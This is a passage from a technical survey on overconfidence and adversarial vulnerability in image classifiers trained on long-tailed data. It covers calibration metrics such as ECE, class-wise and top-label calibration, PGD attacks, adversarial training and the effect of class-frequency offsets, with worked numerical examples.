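# Overconfidence in Long-Tailed Classifiers and Vulnerability to Adversarial Perturbation

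## Long-tailed data, confidence and adversarial examples

An image classifier, today usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Such networks have two well-known weaknesses. First, they are often overconfident, meaning that the probabilities they assign to their answers are higher than the share of those answers that are correct. This matters when people act on those probabilities, as when a doctor rechecks only the scans marked as doubtful. Second, a deliberately chosen change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers studied both weaknesses mostly on datasets with equally many examples of every class. Data outside the laboratory are seldom so balanced, and researchers have more recently begun to study how the two weaknesses are affected when a few classes supply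 most of the examples.

### Long-tailed data

A dataset is long-tailed if a few *head* classes have many training examples and many *tail* classes have few. To distinguish long-tailed data from merely imbalanced data, *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) also requires that class sizes fall off roughly exponentially and that the tail classes be significant in total. The usual measure of severity is the imbalance ratio $K$, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species, has a $K$ of 500.

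Most experiments use artificial versions of two small benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 equal classes. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made them long-tailed by throwing away images according to an exponential rule. If the classes stand in order of size, $C$ is their number and $N$ the original size of each, then class $i$ keeps

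$$n_i = N \cdot K^{-(i-1)/(C-1)}$$

images. The first class keeps everything and the last keeps $N/K$. For CIFAR-10-LT (the suffix marks the long-tailed version) at $K = 100$ this gives 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images. The largest class alone makes up 40% of the training set, and the five smallest together make up 7%. CIFAR-100-LT at the same ratio runs from 500 images down to 5.

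The cut unbalances the classes and also discards three quarters of the data. Cui and colleagues' standard network, a 32-layer ResNet, misclassified 6.61% of test images after training on all of CIFAR-10 and 29.64% after training on the version with $K = 100$. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the imbalance from the effect of the missing images.

The test set normally stays balanced, with the same number of images in every class. This is a convention, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their review that data in real use may well be long-tailed too. The choice of test distribution has a large effect on measured accuracy. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100-LT at $K = 100$ and measured 66.7% accuracy on classes with more than 100 training images, 38.4% on the middle group and 10.8% on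 classes with 20 or fewer. The network's overall accuracy was 39.7% on the balanced test set, but the group averages imply roughly 60% on test images in the same proportions as the training set.

Papers draw the line between head and tail classes in different places. Yuan's tail begins at 20 images. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the RobustLT training method, counts the 80% of classes with the fewest examples as tail. In its main CIFAR-10-LT experiments, which use $K = 50$, the tail therefore includes the third-largest class, with about 2,100 images. By Yuan's threshold that dataset would have no tail, since its smallest class has 100 images. Tail accuracy therefore can't be compared across papers without checking how each one defines the tail.

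### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each picture the last layer of the network produces one score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.84. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits changes nothing. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5 keeps the same prediction but lowers the confidence to 0.63. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence after training, also divides all logits by one number. Confidence can therefore change considerably while every prediction,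 and so the accuracy, stays the same.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. This loss reaches zero only when $p_y$ reaches one, which under softmax requires the true class's logit to be infinitely far above the rest. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that the ideal solution under cross-entropy has an infinite logit for the true class. Training therefore keeps pushing the network towards higher confidence even after it classifies all its training images correctly.

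### Measuring calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if nine in ten of the predictions that it makes with confidence 0.9 are right, six in ten of those with confidence 0.6, and so on. It is overconfident on a group of predictions if its average confidence on that group exceeds its accuracy there. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ test predictions by confidence into $B$ bins of equal width (Zhong and colleagues use 15), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

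$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b) \bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a network makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9 and six are correct. The accuracy in that bin is 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. If the network makes ten more predictions with confidence 0.6 and six are correct, the second bin has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty predictions is 0.15. Papers usually report ECE as a percentage, which here is 15%.

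ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is underconfident by 0.15 gets the same score as one that is overconfident by 0.15. ECE also doesn't separate predictions by class. For example, a bin might contain twenty predictions with confidence 0.9, ten on images from a head class and ten on images from a tail class. If all ten head-class predictions and eight of the tail-class predictions are right, the accuracy is 0.9 and the gap is zero, although the network is underconfident on the head class and overconfident on the tail class. A network can therefore have a low ECE on a whole test set even if it is poorly calibrated on every class.

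### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, within a fixed size limit $\epsilon$, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier get $x + \delta$ wrong. In the work on long-tailed images, the limit nearly always applies to each pixel value separately ($\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$), with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The change is hard to see, but the attacker can choose all 3,072 changes so that their effects on the classifier's output add up.

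Attackers normally use the network's gradients to find such a change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back inside the limit. It typically takes 20 steps of 2/255. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of different attacks, with no settings to tune, and counts a prediction as robust only if none of them changes it.

*Natural accuracy* is accuracy on clean images. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they report accuracy under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested an ordinary network for CIFAR-10-LT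 at $K = 50$. Its accuracy was 77.16% on clean images, 7.01% under a single-step attack and 0% under PGD with 20 steps.

The two accuracies differ by the *boundary error*, the share of images that the network gets right when clean and wrong when attacked:

$$A_{\mathrm{rob}} = A_{\mathrm{nat}} - R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

This holds exactly for the true worst case, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged, so an image that is misclassified when clean can never count as robust. It holds almost exactly for real attacks, which can accidentally correct a wrong answer, though Wu and colleagues found this to be rare.

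Boundary error cannot exceed natural accuracy, so it can mislead when the classes or networks being compared differ in natural accuracy. A class that the network recognises 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points to an attack, and will look more robust than a class that starts at 80% and loses 30. Wu and colleagues compared two networks that were both defended against attacks but differed in the form of the last layer. The first had a natural accuracy of 62.33% and a boundary error of 34.18 points under AutoAttack; the second had 56.59% and 29.36 points. The second network's boundary error was almost 5 points lower, but the two networks lost similar shares of the images they had classified correctly, 55% and 52%, and the second had the lower robust accuracy, 27.23% against 28.15%.

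### Adversarial training

The defence in both of those networks was adversarial training, which means training on attacked images in place of clean ones. It amounts to a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, usually cross-entropy. Training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, a short run of PGD (five steps in Wu and colleagues' experiments) looks for a damaging perturbation of each image in the current batch. The weights then take one step that lowers the loss on those perturbed images. The next batch faces a slightly different network, so the perturbations have to be found afresh, and this makes the method several times as expensive as ordinary training.

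Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. When Wu and colleagues switched to it on CIFAR-10-LT at $K = 50$, their network's clean accuracy fell from 77.16% to 62.33%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 28.15%.

The expectation in the formula is an average over the training set, so larger classes get more weight. On CIFAR-10-LT at $K = 100$, the largest class has a weight of 40% and the smallest 0.4%. Standard adversarial training therefore mostly teaches a network to withstand attacks on head classes. However, an attacker can deliberately target the tail, as Zhang and colleagues remark in *Taming the Long Tail*.

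### Three questions about rare classes

Whether poor calibration and weak resistance to attack have anything to do with each other on long-tailed data depends on three questions.

1. Do rare classes suffer from overconfidence? Zhong and colleagues found networks more overconfident after training on long-tailed data than on balanced data. Their ECE figures pool all classes, though, and authors do not agree on what the word means (in *Taming the Long Tail* it stands for a difference in error between classes).
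2. Does changing a network's confidence change how vulnerable it is? Confidence depends on the gaps between logits for the picture as it is, whereas vulnerability depends on how far the pixels must move before another class's logit overtakes. The softmax formula does not connect the two.
3. Does one cause lie behind both problems? For a simplified task with two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable perturbation sizes, larger for the rare class, can improve robustness and even out the error rates in the same training run. That is a shared remedy, and a shared remedy is weaker evidence than a shared cause.

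## What it means to be overconfident on a rare class

Overconfidence always concerns a group of predictions, so whether a classifier is overconfident on a rare class depends on which predictions one counts under that class. They could be the predictions for images that truly show the class, or the predictions in which the classifier names it. Some authors also use the word for quantities that don't involve confidence at all. At least four things go by the name:

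- The *true-class gap* is average confidence minus accuracy over the images that truly belong to a class, whatever the classifier calls them.
- The *predicted-class gap* is the same difference over the images that the classifier assigns to the class, whatever they really show.
- *Head bias* is the tendency to predict frequent classes too often when all classes are equally common at test time.
- The *class risk gap* is the error rate on a tail class minus the error rate on a head class, on clean or on attacked images.

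### Two hundred test images

Suppose a classifier distinguishes one head class from one tail class, and the test set has 100 images of each. The classifier predicts "head" for 95 of the head images and 60 of the tail images. Its mean confidence is 0.92 for "head" predictions and 0.75 for "tail" predictions. For simplicity, these means are the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

| | Answer "head" | Answer "tail" | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
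|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 head images | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100 tail images | 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.89 | | |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.75 | | |

On the tail images, the mean confidence is (60 × 0.92 + 40 × 0.75) / 100, or 0.85, and the accuracy is 0.40. This true-class gap of 45 points looks like severe overconfidence. But of the 45 images that the classifier predicts are tail, 40 are, so the accuracy of those predictions is 0.89 while their confidence is 0.75. The classifier is therefore underconfident by 14 points when it predicts the rare class.

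Both results are correct. The classifier labeled most of the tail images "head", and its excess confidence is in its "head" answers. Of the 155 "head" answers, 95 are right, so its confidence in them should be 0.61, but it is 0.92.

We can compute head bias and the class risk gap from the counts alone. The classifier predicts "head" for 155 of the 200 images, or 77.5%, when half are head images. Its error rate is 0.60 on the tail class and 0.05 on the head class, so the class risk gap is 0.55. With two equally common classes, the two measures are equivalent, because the excess of "head" predictions over one half (here 0.275) is always half the class risk gap. With more classes, this relation can fail. For example, a classifier that recognises every head class but keeps confusing two tail classes with each other has a large class risk gap and may have no head bias.

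### Why the true class is the wrong group for a calibration test

If all 200 answers stay the same but the confidence changes to 0.61 for every "head" answer and 0.89 for every "tail" answer, confidence equals accuracy for both kinds of answer, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. But its mean confidence on the tail images is still 0.72, and its accuracy on them is still 0.40.

| | Original confidences | After perfect recalibration |
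|---|---|---|
| True-class gap, tail images | +0.45 | +0.32 |
| True-class gap, head images | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| Predicted-class gap, "tail" answers | −0.14 | 0 |
| Predicted-class gap, "head" answers | +0.31 | 0 |
| Share of "head" answers | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Class risk gap | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A perfectly calibrated classifier would show a true-class gap of 32 points here, because the true class is unknown when the classifier makes its prediction. A calibrated classifier that answers "head" with confidence 0.61 should be wrong 39% of the time. Those wrong answers are all on tail images and the right ones are all on head images, so grouping by true class separates the failures from the successes. Grouping by whether the answer was right would be the extreme case, because accuracy on the wrong answers is zero and every classifier looks overconfident on them.

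Forecasters know this problem well. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), pointed out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. The long-tailed version would be a classifier that predicts "tail" for everything with confidence 1, which has no true-class gap on tail images. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a supermarket example in which the sales forecasts are calibrated by construction but look biased when he groups products by how many were sold. For instance, products that sold nothing were all over-forecast, since no forecast can be below zero. He advises grouping by the forecast and then looking at the outcomes, which for a classifier means grouping by predicted class and confidence.

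The true-class gap is still useful to know. A doctor who rechecks only low-confidence scans will want to know whether these include the scans with a missed rare disease. In the original example they don't, since the 60 missed tail images have a mean confidence of 0.92. This is a practical failure whether or not it comes from miscalibration.

A weakness of grouping by predicted class is that the result depends on how common each class is in the test set. If the original classifier, with the same error rates and confidences, is tested on 1,000 head images and 100 tail images, it answers "head" 1,010 times and is right 950 times, an accuracy of 0.94 against a confidence of 0.92. It answers "tail" 90 times and is right 40 times, an accuracy of 0.44 against a confidence of 0.75. On the balanced test set, it was overconfident in its "head" answers and underconfident in its "tail" answers. Here,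 its confidence is about right for "head" answers and 31 points too high for "tail" answers. The true-class gap on tail images is 45 points on both test sets. Any statement about predicted-class gaps therefore has to specify the class distribution of the test set.

### What the overall calibration error leaves out

If every "head" answer in the original example has confidence exactly 0.92 and every "tail" answer 0.75, the two kinds of answer fall into different bins, and the ECE on the balanced test set is 0.27. Their calibration errors have opposite signs, so they would partly cancel if the answers shared a bin.

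Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a medical example. Half the patients receive a diagnosis of disease 1 and half of disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right for 20% of the patients who receive it and the second for all of them. Average accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is zero, yet 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. Someone who hears that she has disease 1 with probability 0.6 cares about other people who heard the same thing. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose *top-label calibration*, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class $\hat{y}$:

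$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{y},\, \mathrm{confidence} = q) = q$$

The matching error in the medical example is 0.4.

They found the same effect, in a milder form, in a ResNet-50 trained on the balanced CIFAR-10. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and overall accuracy was almost the same. But when the network predicted class 1 its accuracy in that range was about 0.2, and when it predicted class 8 it was about 0.9. Few predictions fell there, since nearly 92% had a confidence above 0.9. Even so, across four network designs the error with predicted classes kept apart was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Classes can thus hide one another's errors even without a long tail. (The earlier illustration of twenty predictions at confidence 0.9 sorted the images by true class, so the differences it showed would not on their own prove miscalibration.)

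A more common remedy is *class-wise calibration*. As Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, define it, a classifier is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $i$ and every probability $q$, a share $q$ of the images to which it gives class $i$ the probability $q$ do belong to class $i$. To measure the error, one sorts all $n$ images into $B$ bins by the probability of class $i$, repeats this for each of the $C$ classes, and averages:

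$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_{b,i}|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{freq}_i(S_{b,i}) - \bar{p}_i(S_{b,i}) \bigr|$$

Here $S_{b,i}$ is the set of images whose probability for class $i$ falls in bin $b$, $\mathrm{freq}_i$ is the share of them that truly belong to class $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability the classifier gives to class $i$.

Unlike ECE, this measure also covers the probabilities of classes the classifier did not choose, which contain much of the information about a rare class. In the 200-image example, the classifier gives the tail class an average probability of 0.08 on the images it labels "head", though 39% of them are tail images. On the images it labels "tail", the average is 0.75, though 89% are tail images. It underestimates the tail class in both groups, and its average over the whole test set is 0.23 when the true share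 is 0.50. "The classifier underestimates the rare class" is probably the clearest description of the fault, and it avoids the question of which class's confidence is too high.

Class-wise calibration and top-label calibration set the same requirement for probabilities above one half, because a class with such a probability is always the predicted class. They differ below one half, where a class can have a fairly high probability without being the predicted class.

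A classifier can pass a test of overall calibration and still fail a class-wise one. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and tested its calibration at the 1% level. The test did not reject the hypothesis that confidence matched accuracy overall (p = 0.017), but it rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The predicted probabilities for classes 2 and 4 were off in opposite directions, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

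Class-wise ECE is easy to misread, though, because averaging over classes makes it very small when there are many of them. An image's predicted probabilities and its true label can differ by at most 2 in total across all classes, so the measure can't exceed $2/C$, which is 0.02 for 100 classes. *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2021) reports an ECE of 0.328 and a class-wise ECE of 0.0082 for a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT. The class-wise figure is about two fifths of its maximum. Like ECE, it doesn't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident, which requires the signed gap for each class.

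A classifier can also get a perfect calibration score without using its input. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a classifier for three equally common species of iris that always assigns each species a probability of one third. Its class-wise ECE is zero, so calibration figures mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

The last difficulty is that classifiers seldom predict rare classes, which leaves few answers to measure. An accuracy of 0.89 measured on 45 "tail" answers has a standard error of about 5 points, and spreading those answers over 15 bins would leave an average of three in each. When Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated each predicted class separately on CIFAR-100, the top-label error of their ResNet-50 rose from 0.118 to 0.143. They suspect that some classes came up too rarely to fit. Pooling the tail classes gives steadier estimates but again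 allows errors in different classes to cancel.

### How authors use the word

Zhong and colleagues use "over-confident" to mean miscalibrated. They add that head and medium classes are more prone to this than tail classes, but the plot they cite for this ranking shows predicted probabilities without the matching accuracies. Islam and colleagues also mean miscalibration when they write of "overly confident probabilities for high-frequency classes". In the 200-image example, this miscalibration is the 31-point gap on "head" answers. Both papers place the overconfidence in head classes, but it also matters for rare ones because a tail image can receive a confident "head" answer.

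Researchers who work on adversarial training use "overconfidence" more loosely. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, write that models trained on long-tailed data "usually give higher confidence to the samples from head classes", and call this an overconfidence issue. But a classifier that is right more often on head classes should be more confident on them, and it is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The classifier in the example is more confident on head images than on tail images (0.91 against 0.85), but its confidence on head images is still below its accuracy on them.

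Li and colleagues' explanation is closer to a bias toward head classes. They found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT, the network assigned most attacked images to head classes, whereas on balanced CIFAR-10 its predictions were spread evenly across classes. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because most training images in CIFAR-10-LT belong to head classes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the three largest classes contain 79% of the images, so a perfect classifier would also mostly predict head classes.

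Zhang and colleagues introduce their RobustLT method in almost the same words as Li and colleagues, but in their theory they use "overconfidence" to mean the class risk gap. They call "uneven robustness across classes" a "pattern of overconfidence", and for two classes they measure it by the difference in error rates, on clean or attacked inputs. The classifier in their proofs outputs only +1 or −1, not probabilities, so it has no confidence to compare with its accuracy, and their results about overconfidence cannot concern calibration. A class risk gap can also occur without a long tail. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) cites several studies that found similar gaps after adversarial training on balanced data.

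"Calibrated" can mislead in the same way. In the name of CFA ("class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training"), one of the methods Zhang and colleagues compare with RobustLT, the word appears to mean "tuned for each class" and not to refer to calibrated probabilities. The abstract of *CFA* (2023) is about which adversarial training settings suit which class. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, the method adjusts each class's perturbation size and regularisation during training, using that class's robust accuracy on a validation set. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes the method similarly and adds that it also changes how the network's weights are averaged.

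### Which meaning each question needs

Judging whether rare classes suffer from overconfidence requires measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy for each predicted class on a stated test distribution. This includes "head" answers as well as "tail" answers, because a head-biased classifier mislabels rare images as "head". A gap measured by true class is evidence of miscalibration only if it is larger than the gap the same answers would show after perfect recalibration.

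Testing whether confidence affects vulnerability requires varying confidence itself and measuring robust accuracy. Head bias and the class risk gap cannot replace confidence in this test, because both can stay fixed while confidence changes, as in the recalibrated example.

A common cause would have to explain both why confidence differs from accuracy among the examples assigned to a class and why tail classes lose more accuracy under attack. There is evidence that differences in error rate between classes rise and fall together on clean and attacked inputs, but error rates alone don't show whether the same cause also makes the classifier's confidence wrong.

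## Evidence of overconfidence after training on imbalanced data

In 2021 Zhong and colleagues trained one 32-layer ResNet on all of CIFAR-100 and another on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 100, and compared their calibration using reliability diagrams. These diagrams plot the accuracy in each confidence bin against the confidence, so an overconfident network's bars fall below the diagonal. The network trained on long-tailed data was more overconfident, and they found the same on CIFAR-10-LT and ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes.

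Two other groups measured the calibration error of ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-100-LT at the same ratio. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found an ECE of 32.0% for a 32-layer ResNet with 38.8% accuracy. The 32.8% from Islam and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was for an 18-layer ResNet. If nearly all of this error is overconfidence, as the diagrams suggest, these networks were about 71% confident on average and right 39% of the time.

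Expected calibration error (ECE) grows with the imbalance ratio. On CIFAR-10-LT, Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, found an ECE of 8.39% at a ratio of 10, 17.36% at 50 and 21.79% at 100. Part of this increase may come from having less training data, since the training set shrinks from about 20,400 images at a ratio of 10 to 12,400 at 100. The same caveat applies to Cui and colleagues' error rates and Zhong and colleagues' comparison. Only a comparison with a balanced training set of the same reduced size would separate the effect of imbalance from that of training set size.

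The imbalance ratio alone is also a poor predictor of calibration error across datasets. ImageNet-LT has a ratio of 256, but a 50-layer ResNet that Zhong and colleagues trained on it with cross-entropy had an ECE of only 13.7%. The type of network probably matters too. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that found newer, non-convolutional designs to be well calibrated. The figures above, from 2021 to 2024, all come from convolutional networks, so they may not hold for current models.

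### Mixup and label-aware smoothing

Zhong and colleagues also tested networks already corrected for imbalance by two-stage training, which many methods for long-tailed data use. The whole network first learns from the data as they are, and then only the last layer trains further, on batches in which every class appears equally often. In this second stage, cRT learns new weights for the last layer, while LWS learns only one scale factor per class. Networks trained with either method remained overconfident on CIFAR-100-LT.

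MiSLAS adds three changes to two-stage training. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so training seldom pushes any predicted probability to one. Another change recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, because these averages differ between the two stages. The last change is label-aware smoothing.

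At an imbalance ratio of 100, their starting network had an accuracy of 41.2% and an ECE of 36.3%. This network appears to be LWS rather than plain cross-entropy, since its results with mixup match those they list for LWS with mixup. Mixup in the first stage raised accuracy to 44.2% and lowered the ECE to 22.5%. All three changes together raised accuracy to 47.0% and lowered the ECE to 4.83%.

Label-aware smoothing replaces the usual target, which is one for the true class and zero for the rest. For an image of class $y$ the target for class $i$ becomes

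$$q_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \epsilon_y & \text{if } i = y \\ \epsilon_y / (C-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon_y$ depends on the number of training images $n_y$ in the class. The version that gave the best accuracy is

$$\epsilon_y = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min}) \, \sin\!\left( \frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{n_y - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \right)$$

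Here $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the sizes of the largest and smallest classes. Larger classes get more smoothing under Zhong and colleagues' formulas, although they call the relation negative in their text. On CIFAR-100-LT they set $\epsilon_{\max}$ to 0.4 and $\epsilon_{\min}$ to 0.1. The target probability for the true class is then 0.6 for the largest class (500 images), about 0.81 for a class with 100 images, and 0.9 for the smallest class (5 images).

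With smoothing, the ideal gap between the true class's logit and all the others is no longer infinite:

$$z_y - z_i = \log \frac{(C-1)(1-\epsilon_y)}{\epsilon_y}$$

This comes to 5.0 for the largest class and 6.8 for the smallest. Loss weights that favour rare classes don't have this effect, because they change how much an example counts but leave its target probability at one. When Zhong and colleagues used such weights in the second stage, the ECE was 20.2%.

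They smooth frequent classes more because they believe the network is more overconfident on these classes. They reason that a class with many examples has a stronger effect on its own weights in the last layer, so these weights grow larger and push probabilities towards one. However, the method's success is weak evidence for this belief, because they report choosing the smoothing values for accuracy, and lower targets for frequent classes can raise accuracy on a balanced test set by making the network predict those classes less often.

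Islam and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They smoothed all classes equally in one network and frequent classes slightly more in another. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 the ECE was 4.5% with equal smoothing and 3.8% with the class-dependent kind. They also made temperature scaling depend on class frequency, dividing the logit of class $i$ by

$$T_i = T + \gamma \, \frac{n_i}{n_{\max}}$$

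where $T$ is the best single temperature and $\gamma$ is 0.1. At a ratio of 100, $T$ was 2.01, so the divisor was 2.11 for the most frequent class and 2.02 for the rarest. The single temperature reduced the ECE from 32.8% to 3.7%, and the class-dependent version reduced it to 2.8%. Almost the whole improvement came from lowering confidence everywhere. This does not prove that all classes were equally overconfident, since the ECE pools them.

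### The part that class frequencies explain

Some overconfidence would appear even if training worked perfectly, because class frequencies differ between the long-tailed training set and the balanced test set. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the training data and $p(x \mid i)$ the probability of image $x$ among images of that class. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of class $i$ for an image drawn in the training proportions is

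$$P_{\mathrm{train}}(i \mid x) = \frac{\pi_i \, p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, p(x \mid j)}$$

A network that learns these probabilities exactly has logits

$$z_i = \log p(x \mid i) + \log \pi_i + \text{constant}$$

Each logit therefore contains a class offset, $\log \pi_i$. The offsets of the largest and smallest classes differ by $\log K$, which is 4.6 at an imbalance ratio $K$ of 100. On a balanced test set all classes are equally common, and the correct logits have no such offset. As Sanchez Aimar and colleagues set out, subtracting $\log \pi_i$ from each logit turns the training probabilities into the balanced ones, provided that images within each class look the same in training and testing. (Balanced softmax, a loss discussed later, builds this correction into training.)

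If a training set has 100 head-class images for every tail-class image, an image that is equally likely under both classes has a 100/101, or about 0.99, probability of belonging to the head class. On a balanced test set, that probability is 0.5. A network that learned the training probabilities correctly would therefore classify such images as "head" with about 99% confidence and be wrong half the time on the balanced test set.

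For two classes, the same calculation converts any stated confidence into the probability that would be right on a balanced test set:

| Answer and stated confidence | Correct probability at $K = 10$ | Correct probability at $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Head", 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| "Head", 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| "Head", 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| "Tail", 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| "Tail", 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

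The change in class frequencies makes "head" answers overconfident and "tail" answers underconfident, by an amount that depends on how many images are ambiguous. If an image is a million times more likely under the tail class than under the head class, the offset only reduces the odds from a million to one to ten thousand to one, and the network still answers "tail" with a probability of 0.9999. The full offset of 4.6 applies only between the largest and smallest classes. Two classes picked at random from CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100 typically differ in size by a factor of about five, which gives an offset of 1.6.

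### The part that class frequencies do not explain

If the offset were the main cause of overconfidence, removing it should remove most of the calibration error. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues compare several methods on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, including Bayias, a loss that corrects for class frequencies in the training data. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average confidence if the network is overconfident in every bin.

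| Training method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Implied average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8 | 32.0 | 70.8 |
| Bayias | 43.5 | 24.3 | 67.8 |
| Mixup | 40.8 | 9.6 | 50.4 |

Correcting for class frequencies lowered the ECE by 7.7 points, 4.7 of which came from higher accuracy. Average confidence hardly changed. Mixup lowered the ECE by 22.4 points, although it doesn't change the class proportions in the training data. Class frequencies may not account for exactly 7.7 points of the original error, because a general fall in confidence can also offset errors that come from the class offset. But a large error remains after the correction. Zhu and colleagues also found a large error after logit adjustment, another method that corrects for class frequencies. Their 32-layer ResNets had an ECE of 10.2% on CIFAR-10-LT and 27.9% on CIFAR-100-LT.

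Sanchez Aimar and colleagues point out that subtracting $\log \pi_i$ gives correct balanced probabilities only if the network's probabilities were correct for the training distribution, and in practice they are not. Chen and Su's diagrams support this. They tested a network on a balanced test set and on a validation set with the same long-tailed proportions as its training set, where the change of frequencies plays no part. The network was overconfident on both, and more so on the balanced set, as the derivation predicts. Networks trained on balanced data are also miscalibrated, even though they have no offset. Some of the error that the change of frequencies does not explain may come from training with targets of exactly one, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, and some from memorising the few examples of rare classes.

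The results on iNaturalist 2018 suggest that imbalance doesn't always lead to overconfidence. The dataset's imbalance ratio of 500 is five times that of the usual CIFAR experiments, yet Zhong and colleagues found LWS underconfident there, both with mixup (9.41% ECE) and without it. Their full method, MiSLAS, was also underconfident, with an ECE of 7.67%, while cRT with mixup had an ECE of 1.79%. The second training stage of all these networks used equal class frequencies, which should remove much of the offset, so the results don't show how a plain cross-entropy network would behave on this dataset. They do show that extra smoothing can be inappropriate for a network trained on long-tailed data. MiSLAS used a smoothing value of 0.4 for the largest class on iNaturalist, the same as on CIFAR-100-LT, where it worked well.

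### Frequent classes or rare ones?

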